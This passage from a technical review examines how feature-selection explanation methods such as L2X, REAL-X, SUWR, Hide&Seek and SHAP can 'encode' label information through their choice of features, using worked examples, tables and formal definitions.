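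A similar argument applies when labels are uncertain. Each possible selection can serve as an index into a list of probabilities, and choosing two pixels out of 784 allows a list of 306,936 entries. The switch example needs only two entries, because the probability that y = 1 is always 0.1 or 0.9. A selector could mark c when the probability is 0.9 and nothing when it is 0.1. The predictor would then reach an average log-likelihood of −0.33, as good as with all three bits, with an average of only half a feature marked. To get the same score from the values alone, the selector would have to mark two features.

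### Leaving out the control-flow feature

The second result concerns labels that follow a decision tree. Some features determine which branch applies, and each leaf has its own set of features that determine the label. Jethani and colleagues show that the joint objective favours leaving out the features that only determine the branch.

The proof compares a selector that marks every feature along the path, including the control-flow features, with one that marks only the features at the leaf. Each leaf has a different set of features, so the predictor can recover the branch from the selection, and both selectors allow equally good predictions. The second selector scores higher because it marks fewer features. In the switch example, it marks a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and scores −0.33 − λ, while a selector that also marks c scores −0.33 − 2λ.

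The proof does not consider other selectors. The code described above, which marks c or nothing, does even better, at −0.33 − λ/2. That code includes the control-flow feature, but only as an arbitrary symbol.

Omitting such a feature could matter in medicine. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the best guide to the severity of the disease. If it is normal, the pain may not come from the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A jointly trained explainer could mark the cardiac imaging for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever marking troponin, so a doctor would not learn that the troponin result determined which test mattered.

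A complement predictor would not detect this kind of omission. If the selector marks a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, the complement predictor always receives c and the bit that the label does not copy. It cannot predict the label better than chance from these inputs, so the selector incurs no penalty for leaving out c.

### Training the predictor on random selections

Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X, which trains the predictor independently of the selector. The predictor is a masked-input predictor, so it trains on random selections and has no opportunity to learn a code. The selector learns to choose features that help this predictor, again with a penalty of λ per feature. The predictor can train before the selector or alongside it, with similar results.

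In the switch example, marking c to signal a probability of 0.9 no longer works, because the predictor has learned that c alone carries no information and returns 0.5. Marking c alongside the bit that the label copies improves the score. With the copied bit alone, the average log-likelihood is −0.44, because the predictor gives the matching label a probability of 0.7 when the true figure is 0.9. Adding c raises the average to −0.33, which outweighs the penalty for selecting another feature as long as λ is below about 0.12. When λ is higher, the selector leaves c out again. Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X can encode when it may select only a few features.

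Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X. They built BASE-X as a jointly trained method that uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X, which makes it possible to separate the effect of joint training from that of a better optimiser.

The first comparison used the handwritten digits. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest selections that kept accuracy within five percentage points of a model with access to every pixel, which scored 97.8%. They then gave the same selections to a separate masked-input predictor:

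| Method | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy with a separate masked-input predictor |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel per image. Its own predictor identified 96% of the digits from that pixel, while a separate predictor identified only 11.4%, little better than guessing. The 11.4% may be somewhat too low, because masked-input predictors can be unreliable for very small selections. But the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits almost perfectly, so most of the information must have come from the pixel's position. BASE-X marked few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, which also looks like a code.

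The second comparison tested whether the methods find control-flow features, using synthetic data that the developers of L2X and INVASE had themselves used as a benchmark. Each input has eleven independent, normally distributed features. The sign of the eleventh decides which of two formulas generates the label, and each formula uses its own two or four features. The eleventh feature is therefore relevant to every input, and a perfect method would always select it. The three datasets combine different pairs of formulas:

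| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 100% |

The theory predicts rates of zero for the joint methods. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete training and L2X's to its fixed number of selections, which left room for the feature without penalty. REAL-X found the control-flow feature every time but selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. In the first dataset, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections and 1.3% of INVASE's.

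The third comparison used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. A model given the whole image was right 78.0% of the time, and all four methods reached at least 73% with their own predictors. With the separate predictor, accuracy fell to 54.0% for L2X, 52.3% for INVASE and 51.7% for BASE-X, all close to chance. Jethani and colleagues report that REAL-X did better.

Finally, they asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' selections on 50 of these X-rays by whether the marked areas were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The ranking is strong evidence that REAL-X marks medically sensible areas, such as the edges of the heart. It is weaker evidence about encoding, because a selector can also pass on a decision through plausible features, as the example of the word "disappointed" shows.

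### Doubts about separate training

Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, found the same problem in VIBI, another jointly trained explainer, which reached 72% accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant part of the image. They accept the reasoning behind REAL-X but point out two limitations. A predictor is hard to train well on random selections when there are many features, and the selector learns what is useful to this one predictor rather than to models in general. They instead train a network to reconstruct a complete image from the selected pixels, with random background values elsewhere, and pass the reconstruction to the original classifier.

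Karner's experiments are less favourable to separate training. They used linear models with 16 independent features, for which the best selection can be computed exactly. To detect encoding, Karner trained a network to predict the model's output from which features were selected, without their values. This should be impossible, because each feature is equally likely to be positive or negative. With L2X it was possible whenever the selection was small. Encoding was strongest when the selection was too small to account for half of the variance in the output, even with the most important features. For a model with 16 equal weights, that meant selections of up to seven features.

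Karner then trained the predictor first, on random selections, and the selector afterwards. Encoding did not fall significantly, and in some cases it seemed to increase. Karner was unsure why. The result suggests that separate training may not be enough by itself to prevent encoding. It does not overturn the findings of Jethani and colleagues, because it comes from a master's thesis on six simple models, and the implementation differs from REAL-X in some details.

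Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They allow a selector to use only the values that it ends up marking: changing an unmarked feature must not change the probability of the selection. This is a strict rule, since it also excludes selections that reveal something about unmarked features with no bearing on the label. For a toy problem with ten fair bits, they calculated the lowest prediction error that any selector could achieve under this rule for a given average number of features. The label was

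y = (x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8 + x_9x_10)²

L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded this limit, so their selections must have carried extra information. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from only two features, even though the label depends on all five products.

The switch example shows one way REAL-X could beat the limit even though its predictor can't learn a code. If a selector may mark only one bit and has to follow the rule, it must choose without regard to the input, and the best possible score is −0.61. A selector that looks at c and then marks the bit that the label copies gets −0.44 from the same predictor. The predictor uses only the value it receives, but the selector has used c to decide which value to show.

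Oosterhuis and colleagues propose SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), a method that follows their rule by design. It starts with every feature hidden. At each step it decides whether to stop and, if not, which feature to reveal next, using only the values already revealed. It can't hide a feature again. In the switch example, SUWR could reveal c first and then a or b, which gives a score of −0.33 with two features and leaves nothing important out. The drawback is that the first choice can't depend on the input, so SUWR can't go straight to the part of an image that contains the evidence. The method also needs a separate step for each feature or group of features, which makes it slow for large inputs.

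Oosterhuis and colleagues also repeated the control-flow test on similar synthetic data. SUWR and REAL-X selected the control-flow feature 100% of the time, while INVASE selected it 56% of the time in one dataset and 41% in another. TabNet selected it about 99% of the time in both, even though it had clearly exceeded the limit in the toy problem. A method can therefore find control-flow features reliably and still pass on information through its selections.

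### Filling the gaps with random draws

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, return to joint training but remove the blanks. Their selector gives each feature a weight m_i between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

z_i = m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) r_i

where r_i is a value of the same feature drawn at random from the training data. A weight of 0 replaces the feature completely, but the replacement looks like an ordinary measurement, so the predictor has no obvious sign that anything is missing. Because the weights vary continuously, standard training methods can adjust both networks at once. On the synthetic data, Hide&Seek needed 5 seconds for training and explanation, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

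Ellinson and colleagues focus on switch features, their term for features that affect the label only through which part of their range the value falls in. These include more than control-flow features. For example, an ice-cream seller might make sales only when the temperature is at least 25°C. If unselected features are blanked out, a joint system can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "warm". This system scores better on the objective than one that always marks the temperature, because it predicts just as well with smaller selections.

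By this argument, a selector could miss a switch feature without losing accuracy at least as often as the feature falls in the most common part of its range. If 80% of days are warm, the system can leave out the temperature on 80% of days. In the synthetic datasets, the eleventh feature is negative half of the time, so the lower bound is 50%. Ellinson and colleagues stress that training may not find such a strategy, and that other strategies could miss the feature more often. The second result of Jethani and colleagues implies that a selector could leave out the eleventh feature every time in these datasets.

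Over 20 runs on each dataset, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified the switch feature at a median rate of 100%, compared with about 51% for INVASE and about 58% for L2X. INVASE's failures to identify the switch feature explain nearly all of its omissions of relevant features. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected these failures by hand, the share of relevant features that INVASE found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%.

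The random draws could still leak which features the selector marked. Hide&Seek uses independent fill, so a replaced value may not fit the others. A predictor that has learned how the features are related could recognise such a value as a replacement and infer that the selector did not mark that feature. Ellinson and colleagues argue that this is much harder to learn than what a blank means. In a test with correlated features, Hide&Seek identified the switch feature at least 99.4% of the time, even at a correlation of 0.9.

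In theory, they would prefer to draw replacements that fit the selected values, which they say would make leakage impossible. But their argument treats the selection as fixed, whereas a selector chooses it after seeing the input. Suppose the label equals a fair bit, which the selector marks only when it is 1. When the bit is 0, the predictor receives a random replacement, which is 0 half of the time. A 0 can reach the predictor only if the true bit is 0, so it reveals the label although the selector did not mark the feature. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for a related replacement method. The continuous weights are another gap, because a feature with a weight of 0.4 counts as unselected even though 40% of its value reaches the predictor.

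The method has also had mixed results on more realistic inputs. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit card customers, whose monthly bills and payments are highly correlated, and generated artificial labels from them with the formulas of the synthetic datasets. Age served as the switch feature. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant features that a method finds with the share of its selections that are relevant:

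| How the label depends on the features | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Sum of four squares | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Mixed formula with four features | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Age switches between product and squares | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Age switches between product and mixed formula | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Age switches between squares and mixed formula | 71 | 62 | 52 |

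Hide&Seek did best in all three cases with a switch, but between 28% and 39% of the features it marked in those cases were irrelevant. Without a switch, Hide&Seek and INVASE were within a point of each other on two of the formulas, but for the sum of squares, INVASE found every relevant feature while Hide&Seek found two-thirds.

All of these scores measure whether a method recovers the features that generated the label, not encoding in general, and TabNet's results show that the two can differ. On handwritten digits, where nobody knows the correct selection, Ellinson and colleagues compared the marked patches by eye. Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left-hand arcs that distinguish an 8 from a 3, but a visual comparison can't show how much of the answer the choice of patches gave away.

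## A formal definition of encoding

The results on trained selectors apply to particular methods. Jethani and colleagues proved theirs for pairs of networks that share one objective, and they described encoding only in words. Checking a different method requires a definition that doesn't depend on how the method works. Puli and colleagues provide one that covers any method that takes an input and returns a selection.

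### What a user learns from an explanation

A user who sees an explanation knows two facts. The features in the set v have the values shown, and the method chose v. These two facts together are equivalent to the explanation, because anyone who knows both could write the explanation down:

{the explanation is (v, x_v)} = {the features in v have the values x_v} ∩ {e(x) = v}

Puli and colleagues express the second fact with a selection indicator E_v, which equals 1 when the method selects exactly the set v and 0 otherwise. For someone who sees the explanation, the probability of a label is then

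q(y | explanation) = q(y | x_v, E_v = 1)

A masked-input predictor estimates q(y | x_v), which does not condition on the method having chosen v. This probability equals the probability of y given both the values and the choice only if the choice gives no information about y beyond what the values give.

A method is encoding if, with probability above zero, it produces explanations for which the label y and the indicator E_v are dependent given the values x_v. The probability must be above zero so that a few exceptional values of continuous features, each of which has probability zero, don't count. Under this definition, a method can encode on some inputs and not on others.

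In the switch example, the rule marks a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, so the indicator for a is the same as c. Given a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 if c = 1 and 0.5 if c = 0, so it depends on the indicator. A quarter of all inputs produce the explanation "a = 1", so the rule is encoding. The same calculation works for the other three possible explanations.

A user who sees "a = 1" should expect y = 1 with probability 0.9 if they know the rule, and 0.7 if they use only the value of a. The difference comes from c, which the explanation doesn't show.

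### Two conditions for encoding

Puli and colleagues prove that a method encodes exactly when two conditions hold together for some selection v, over a set of values with positive probability:

- The values do not settle the selection. Someone who sees only x_v can't be certain that the method chose v.
- The selection adds information about the label. Among inputs with the same x_v, the label's probabilities differ between those where the method chose v and those where it didn't.

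A short calculation shows why both are necessary. Let p be the probability that the method chose v, given x_v. The probability of a label given the values alone is a weighted average of the two cases:

q(y | x_v) = p × q(y | x_v, E_v = 1) + (1 − p) × q(y | x_v, E_v = 0)

Subtracting this from the probability given the whole explanation leaves

q(y | x_v, E_v = 1) − q(y | x_v) = (1 − p) × [ q(y | x_v, E_v = 1) − q(y | x_v, E_v = 0) ]

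The left side is the change in the label's probability that comes from knowing the selection. On the right, the first factor is zero if the values settle the selection, and the second is zero if the selection adds no information. The table applies this to five rules for the switch example, one of which uses an extra fair coin d that has no connection with anything else:

| Rule | Explanation seen | p | Pr(y = 1) if the rule chose v | Pr(y = 1) if it didn't | Pr(y = 1) from the values alone | Encoding? |
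|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark a if c = 1, otherwise b | a = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | yes |
| Mark a if d = 1, otherwise b | a = 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | no |
| Mark a and c if c = 1, otherwise b and c | a = 1, c = 1 | 1 | 0.9 | n/a | 0.9 | no |
| Mark c if y = 1 has probability 0.9, otherwise nothing | c = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Always mark a | a = 1 | 1 | 0.7 | n/a | 0.7 | no |

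The second rule shows why the first condition isn't enough. A user who sees "a = 1" can't tell from the value that the rule would mark a, because the choice depended on the hidden coin d. But the user learns from the selection only how the coin landed, which is irrelevant to the label. Puli and colleagues use a similar example, in which the sign of a pure noise feature decides which of two informative features to mark. A definition that prohibited every hidden influence on the selection would reject such a method, even though its selection reveals nothing about the label.

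The third rule shows why the second condition isn't enough. Its selection depends on c, which matters for the label, but c is among the marked values. The user can therefore see why the rule selected those features, and the selection adds no information beyond those values.

### The known patterns of encoding

Before this definition, researchers described encoding through separate examples. Puli and colleagues group these examples into three patterns and show how each meets the definition. In all three, the selection varies with features that the explanation leaves out, and those features carry further information about the label.

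The simplest pattern uses position. Suppose a method marks the first pixel in photographs of dogs and the second pixel in photographs of cats, and both pixels are always background. The first pixel's value is independent of the animal, so the probability that the method marked it, given its value, is the share of dogs in the data. The values therefore don't determine which pixel was marked. Once the user knows which one was, the probability of a dog goes to 1 or 0. The height and hair colour in the pneumonia example work the same way, as does the fourth rule in the table.

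In the second pattern, which Puli and colleagues call prediction-based encoding, the method first predicts the label from the whole input and then marks a feature that seems to support that prediction. Their example uses two kinds of film review. One kind begins "My day was terrible" and then calls the film either good or not great. The other first calls the film either not great or terrible, and then says that the day was not great. "Terrible" is usually a stronger sign of a bad review than "not great". A method could therefore read that the film was not great, predict a negative review, and mark "terrible", even though that word described the day.

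To see how this fits the definition, suppose the four possible reviews are equally common and only the film's adjective decides the sentiment. The fourth word is "terrible" in three of them, and two of those three are negative, so the word alone gives a 2/3 probability that the review is negative. But the method marks "terrible" only in the two negative reviews, and marks "good" in the third. A reader who knows this can be certain that a review is negative when "terrible" is marked. The marked word looks like a sensible reason, as "disappointed" did in the earlier example.

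Puli and colleagues prove that this pattern encodes under certain conditions. Roughly, there must be a feature that the method marks only when the probability of the label is above some threshold, and the feature's value must not reveal whether the probability is above that threshold. A method that marks the single strongest-looking feature therefore encodes in some datasets but not all.

The third pattern, which Puli and colleagues call marginal encoding, leaves out a control-flow feature. The first rule in the table is an example, and so is an explainer that marks a cardiac scan or a chest X-ray without showing the troponin result that determined which one mattered. Unlike a background pixel, the marked feature is relevant to the label, but the user isn't shown when it is relevant.

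As a check, Puli and colleagues built one method of each kind for a version of the switch example with two additional noise bits. They trained small decision trees on 1,000 samples to guess, from only the values in a given selection, whether the method had made that selection. The trees were right 61% of the time for the position code and 51% for the other two, so the values did not determine the selection. In all three cases, the label's estimated distribution also differed between inputs with the selection and inputs without it.

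The definition also covers explanations that mark nothing. Ellinson and colleagues describe an ice-cream seller who makes sales only on warm days. A system could mark the temperature only on the 20% of days that are cold. On a warm day, the user then sees an empty explanation. Without any values, the probability of sales is 0.8, but someone who knows the marking rule can infer from the empty explanation that it is 1. On a cold day, the user sees a temperature such as 10°C and can tell from the value itself why the system marked it. The system therefore encodes on the 80% of days that are warm.

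### What you see is what you get

If a method is non-encoding, then with probability 1 its explanations satisfy

q(y | explanation) = q(y | x_v)

If an explanation is non-encoding, a user can interpret the values of the selected features alone and ignore how the method chose those features. If the explanation predicts the label well, so do the values. Puli and colleagues call this a "what you see is what you get" property.

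They illustrate the alternative with a version of the switch example in which the label always equals the chosen bit. Suppose two inputs both have a = 0 and b = 1 and differ only in c. If c = 0, the label is 1 and the first rule in the table gives the explanation "b = 1". If c = 1, the label is 0 and the explanation is "a = 0". A user who compares the two cases sees the label and the explanation change while a and b stay the same, and neither explanation shows why. Because the rule never marks c, the user might also conclude that c is irrelevant.

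Puli and colleagues also describe the property more strongly, saying that a non-encoding explanation contains all the informative inputs used to produce it. This is not quite true if "used" refers to the method's computation. For example, a rule could mark a when c and the coin d differ, and b when they are the same. The rule has to read c, which is informative once a is known, but it never shows c. Because d is a fair coin, c and d differ half the time whatever the value of c, so the selection carries no information about c or the label, and the rule is non-encoding. The property therefore limits what a user can learn from the selection, but does not guarantee that the explanation shows every informative input the method read.

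A non-encoding explanation also isn't guaranteed to be useful. A method that marks hair colour for every patient is non-encoding, since its selection never varies and so can't be related to anything. The explanation predicts the diagnosis no better than chance, but the user isn't misled about this, because anyone who checks will find that hair colour reveals nothing about pneumonia.

A non-encoding explanation also need not be short. A method that marks all 784 pixels of every digit is non-encoding for the same reason, and the marked values contain all the information the input has about the label. The definition is therefore a constraint to combine with other goals, such as predicting the label well from a few features. In the switch example, the constraint conflicts with that goal. The third rule in the table is non-encoding and predicts as well as the full input, but it needs two features.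 If a method can mark only one feature, the first rule is among the best at predicting the label from the marked value, but it encodes.

### Encoding and faithfulness

Users often want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how a model reached its prediction. Puli and colleagues note that faithfulness has no agreed formal definition. They argue that encoding explanations are unfaithful in one respect, because features outside the explanation control what it shows. But non-encoding explanations can be unfaithful too.

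In the earlier proxy example, a model outputs x_1 and never reads the correlated feature x_2. A method that always marks x_2 is non-encoding, and x_2 helps predict the output, but the explanation marks a feature the model does not use. Removing encoding therefore does not stop an explanation from crediting a feature only because it correlates with others.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) gives a more precise definition of faithfulness for graph neural networks, which make predictions about things like molecules from their nodes and connections. It calls an explanation faithful if it is both sufficient and necessary. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation does. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two bits is 1, and the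 input is (1, 1). An explanation that marks only the first bit is sufficient, because the output is 1 whatever the second bit is. It isn't necessary, because the second bit would keep the output at 1 if the first changed.

Full sufficiency rules out encoding. If the marked values guarantee the model's prediction for every input, knowing which features were marked can't add any information about the prediction. But an explanation can be free of encoding without being sufficient, as the method that always marks hair colour shows. It is also hard to say in general how encoding relates to faithfulness. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) found that existing measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable, so an explanation can score well on one and badly on another.

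Whether a method encodes also depends on whether it explains the labels in the data or the model's outputs. Take the earlier poor model, which outputs 0.7 when a = 1 and 0.3 when a = 0, and apply the rule that marks a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. This rule encodes when used to explain the data but not when used to explain the poor model, because the model ignores c and so the selection gives no information about its output. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the explanation concerns the data or the model before testing it.

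### How correlation affects encoding

The definition depends on the joint distribution of the features, so the same method can encode in one population and not in another. Correlation between features can remove encoding if the marked values reveal what drove the selection. Puli and colleagues describe images with a coloured patch and two photographs of animals. If the patch is blue, the label is the animal in the top photograph, and if it is red, the label is the animal in the bottom one. A method that marks only the photograph that determines the label encodes, because that photograph doesn't show the colour of the patch.

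If both photographs had a tint of the same colour as the patch, someone who saw a blue-tinted top photograph would know that the patch was blue and that the method would therefore mark this photograph. The values would determine the selection, so the method would no longer encode, even though its rule had not changed. The proof that marginal encoding meets the definition excludes such cases by assuming that the features in each branch do not determine the control-flow feature.

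A weaker correlation has mixed effects. In the switch example, suppose a agrees with c 90% of the time, while b remains an independent fair coin. For the rule that marks a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, the probabilities are as follows:

| Explanation | Share of inputs | Pr(y = 1) given the explanation | Pr(y = 1) from the value, independent bits | Pr(y = 1) from the value, correlated bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
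| a = 1 | 45% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| a = 0 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| b = 1 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| b = 0 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.46 |

With the correlated bits, the gap between what a user learns from the explanation "a = 1" and what the value reveals falls from 0.2 to 0.04, because seeing a = 1 makes it very likely that c = 1. But for "b = 0" the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.36. If a always agrees with c, "a = 1" no longer encodes, but "b = 0" still does, because the value of b carries no information about c, so a user can't tell from it whether the label copied a or b. To remove encoding completely, the marked values in every explanation the method produces have to let a user tell which input the label depends on, as the tint does for both photographs.

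Correlation can also create encoding. The rule that marks a or b according to the coin d does not encode when d is pure noise. But if d equals c 90% of the time, then among inputs with a = 1 the label is 1 with probability 0.86 when d = 1 and 0.54 when d = 0. The rule now encodes, although c alone decides which bit the label copies. Similarly, a method might choose which test result to mark according to the patient's ward, which could be unrelated to the diagnosis in one hospital and closely related to it in another. A method checked on one group of patients might therefore need to be checked again on another.

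### Label leakage and feature leakage

A few months before Puli and colleagues' paper appeared, Oosterhuis and colleagues had published essentially the same condition under a different name. They define a selector as free of label leakage if

q(y | x_v) = q(y | x_v, E_v = 1)

for every explanation it can produce. They prove that this is equivalent to a statement in the opposite direction, that the probability of a selection given the marked values doesn't depend on the label. The rule that marks a when c = 1 and b otherwise fails this test too. Among inputs with a = 1, it marks a in 64% of cases where y = 1 but in only 17% of cases where y = 0.

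They also define feature leakage, which occurs when the selection reveals something about the values of the unmarked features. In one of their examples, the inputs are two independent fair bits and the label is their sum. The selector marks the first bit if both are 1, marks nothing if both are 0, and marks the second if they differ. A user who sees "first bit = 1" can infer that the second bit is also 1 and that the sum is 2. Each of the four possible explanations reveals both bits and the label, although the selector marks only three-quarters of a bit on average.

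The strict rule that their SUWR method follows forbids both kinds of leakage. They justify forbidding feature leakage partly by arguing that it implies label leakage whenever features and labels are correlated, so preventing one without the other seems infeasible. The rule based on the coin d is a counterexample, because it leaks the value of d, an unmarked feature, but nothing about the label, even though a and b are both correlated with the label. Puli and colleagues' definition permits such a rule. The definition is therefore more precise about what misleads a user, but harder to enforce, because one has to know which hidden influences on a selection are related to the label. SUWR can avoid leakage without this knowledge.

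The strict rule also leaves very little freedom when every combination of feature values is possible. In the switch example, a selector that must mark exactly one bit has to choose without using the bits' values. The probability of marking a can depend only on a, and likewise for b and c, and the three probabilities must add up to 1 for every input. If a changes while b and c stay the same, only the probability of marking a could change, but it can't, because the total would no longer be 1. Correlation between features can relax this constraint. If a and c are always equal, a selector can mark a when both are 1 and c when both are 0, since a reader can then tell from the marked value why the selector chose that bit.

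"Label leakage" has a second meaning. Puli and colleagues use it for the problem in *Don't be fooled* by Jethani and colleagues, where the explanation method has access to the observed label as well as the input. Such a method could mark a when y = 1 and b when y = 0, revealing the label with certainty, even in the 10% of cases where the label flipped at random. No method with access only to the input can do that. Puli and colleagues consider this a related problem and leave extending their definition to cover it for future work.

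### Defining attribution by the data distribution

In a later paper, *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) argue that the field had lacked a formal statement of the problem that attribution methods should solve. They define an attribution score as valid only if the distribution of the data supports it. In practice, a method must build its explanations from real, unmodified data, not artificial inputs. Their definition does not consider what the selection reveals.

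LIME fails this test because it fits its simple model to randomly generated points around the input. The variant DLIME passes because it takes neighbouring points from the dataset. SHAP passes if the classifier is retrained for every subset of features, but this is infeasible. In its usual form, SHAP fails because it fills in missing features independently, which creates artificial inputs, a problem Kumar and colleagues had also criticised. Li and Ting acknowledge that LIME and this form of SHAP serve a different purpose, understanding the model across all possible inputs, but they consider that purpose of limited practical use.

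Their own method, DFAX, scores each feature separately. It compares how common the feature's value is among inputs that the classifier assigns to the same class and among all other inputs:

score of feature i = p(x_i | same class) − p(x_i | other classes)

For continuous features, DFAX estimates these densities by smoothing the data. It needs only a dataset and the classifier's predictions on that data, so it works even when the classifier is unavailable. With true labels in place of predictions, it can explain the data instead of the model. Because it scores each feature separately, it also assigns no importance to a suppressor that is independent of the predicted class.

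The switch example shows that meeting Li and Ting's definition doesn't prevent encoding. Suppose the classifier always predicts the more likely label, and the scores are calculated from exact frequencies instead of smoothed densities. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the prediction is 1. Three of the four inputs with prediction 1 have a = 1, compared with one of the four with prediction 0, so a scores 0.5. By the same calculation, b scores −0.5. The score for c is 0 for this and every other input, because each value of c is equally common in the two classes.

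Suppose the method shows only the feature with the highest score, or a if there is a tie. When a and b differ, the bit that matches the prediction scores highest, and this is the bit that the label copies. The method therefore in effect uses c to decide which bit to show. Among inputs with a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 if the method shows a and 0.1 if it shows b. This is prediction-based encoding, even though the method uses only real data.

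A method can also break Li and Ting's rule without encoding. For example, a method that uses artificial inputs to find the feature with the highest average importance, and then marks that feature in every case, breaks the rule but can't encode. Li and Ting restrict the inputs a method may use to calculate its scores, while Puli and colleagues restrict what a user can infer from the resulting selection. Li and Ting's criterion is also less exact. They use examples and a ban on artificial inputs to explain what it means for a distribution to "support" a score, but they give no equation to test.

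### Explanations built into graph networks

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows a related failure in graph networks that produce their own explanations by marking part of the graph. Many such networks can predict as well as possible while giving explanations that are unrelated to how they infer the label. The label could reach the final prediction through the choice of which part to mark, which would be encoding. It could also reach the prediction through the internal representations of the marked nodes. These networks typically pass information between neighbouring nodes before they make a prediction, so a marked node's representation may include information from unmarked nodes, even if the marked node's original features reveal nothing.

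Puli and colleagues' definition doesn't cover the second route, since it compares the label with the selection and the original values and leaves out what happens inside the model. This gap matters for audits because Azzolin and colleagues found that an attacker can plant such explanations to hide a model's use of sensitive attributes, and that they can also arise naturally in training. Most existing faithfulness measures can miss them, so the researchers propose a new one and report that it reliably marks these explanations as unfaithful in both situations.

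## When SHAP, integrated gradients, saliency and attention encode

SHAP, integrated gradients and saliency maps can encode, because the definition of encoding applies to any method that produces a selection. Unlike trained selectors, which encode because a code improves their score during training, these methods are fixed formulas with no training score to improve.

### SHAP scores for the switch example

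The switch example has only eight inputs, so exact SHAP scores can be computed by hand. The scores below were calculated for this report and do not come from Puli and colleagues. They explain the probability that y = 1, which averages 0.5 over all inputs. Because the three bits are independent, conditional fill and independent fill give the same result, and F(S) is the average probability over the inputs that match the known bits.

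For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the probability is 0.9. SHAP averages each bit's contribution over the six orders in which the bits could become known:

| Order | Change from a | Change from b | Change from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| a, c, b | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| b, a, c | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| b, c, a | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| c, a, b | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
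| Average (SHAP score) | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.20 |

The same calculation for every input gives the following scores. The last two columns rank the bits by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign:

| a | b | c | Pr(y = 1) | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Top one | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0 | b | a, b |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 | a | a, b |
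| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | b | b, c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | a | a, c |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.20 | b | b, c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | a | a, c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | b | a, b |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | a | a, b |

The feature with the highest SHAP score is a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, which is the rule that the previous section showed to be encoding. A user who keeps only the top feature therefore gets an encoding explanation on every input. The scores themselves are still reasonable, since the copied bit matters most and c gets credit whenever a and b differ.

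Explanations that mark the top two features don't encode. When a and b are equal, the method marks both, which a user can tell from their values. When they differ, the method marks c and the copied bit. A user who sees a = 1 and c = 1 can infer that b = 0, since otherwise the method would have marked b instead of c. But the label copies a in this case, so knowing b doesn't help predict it. These explanations also predict the label as well as all three bits do, with an average log-likelihood of −0.33.

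### Integrated gradients and plain gradients

Gradients require a function that is also defined between 0 and 1. The simplest choice for the switch example is

f(a, b, c) = 0.1 + 0.8 × [ c a + (1 − c) b ]

which matches the correct probability at all eight inputs. It is multilinear, meaning that no term contains the same variable more than once.

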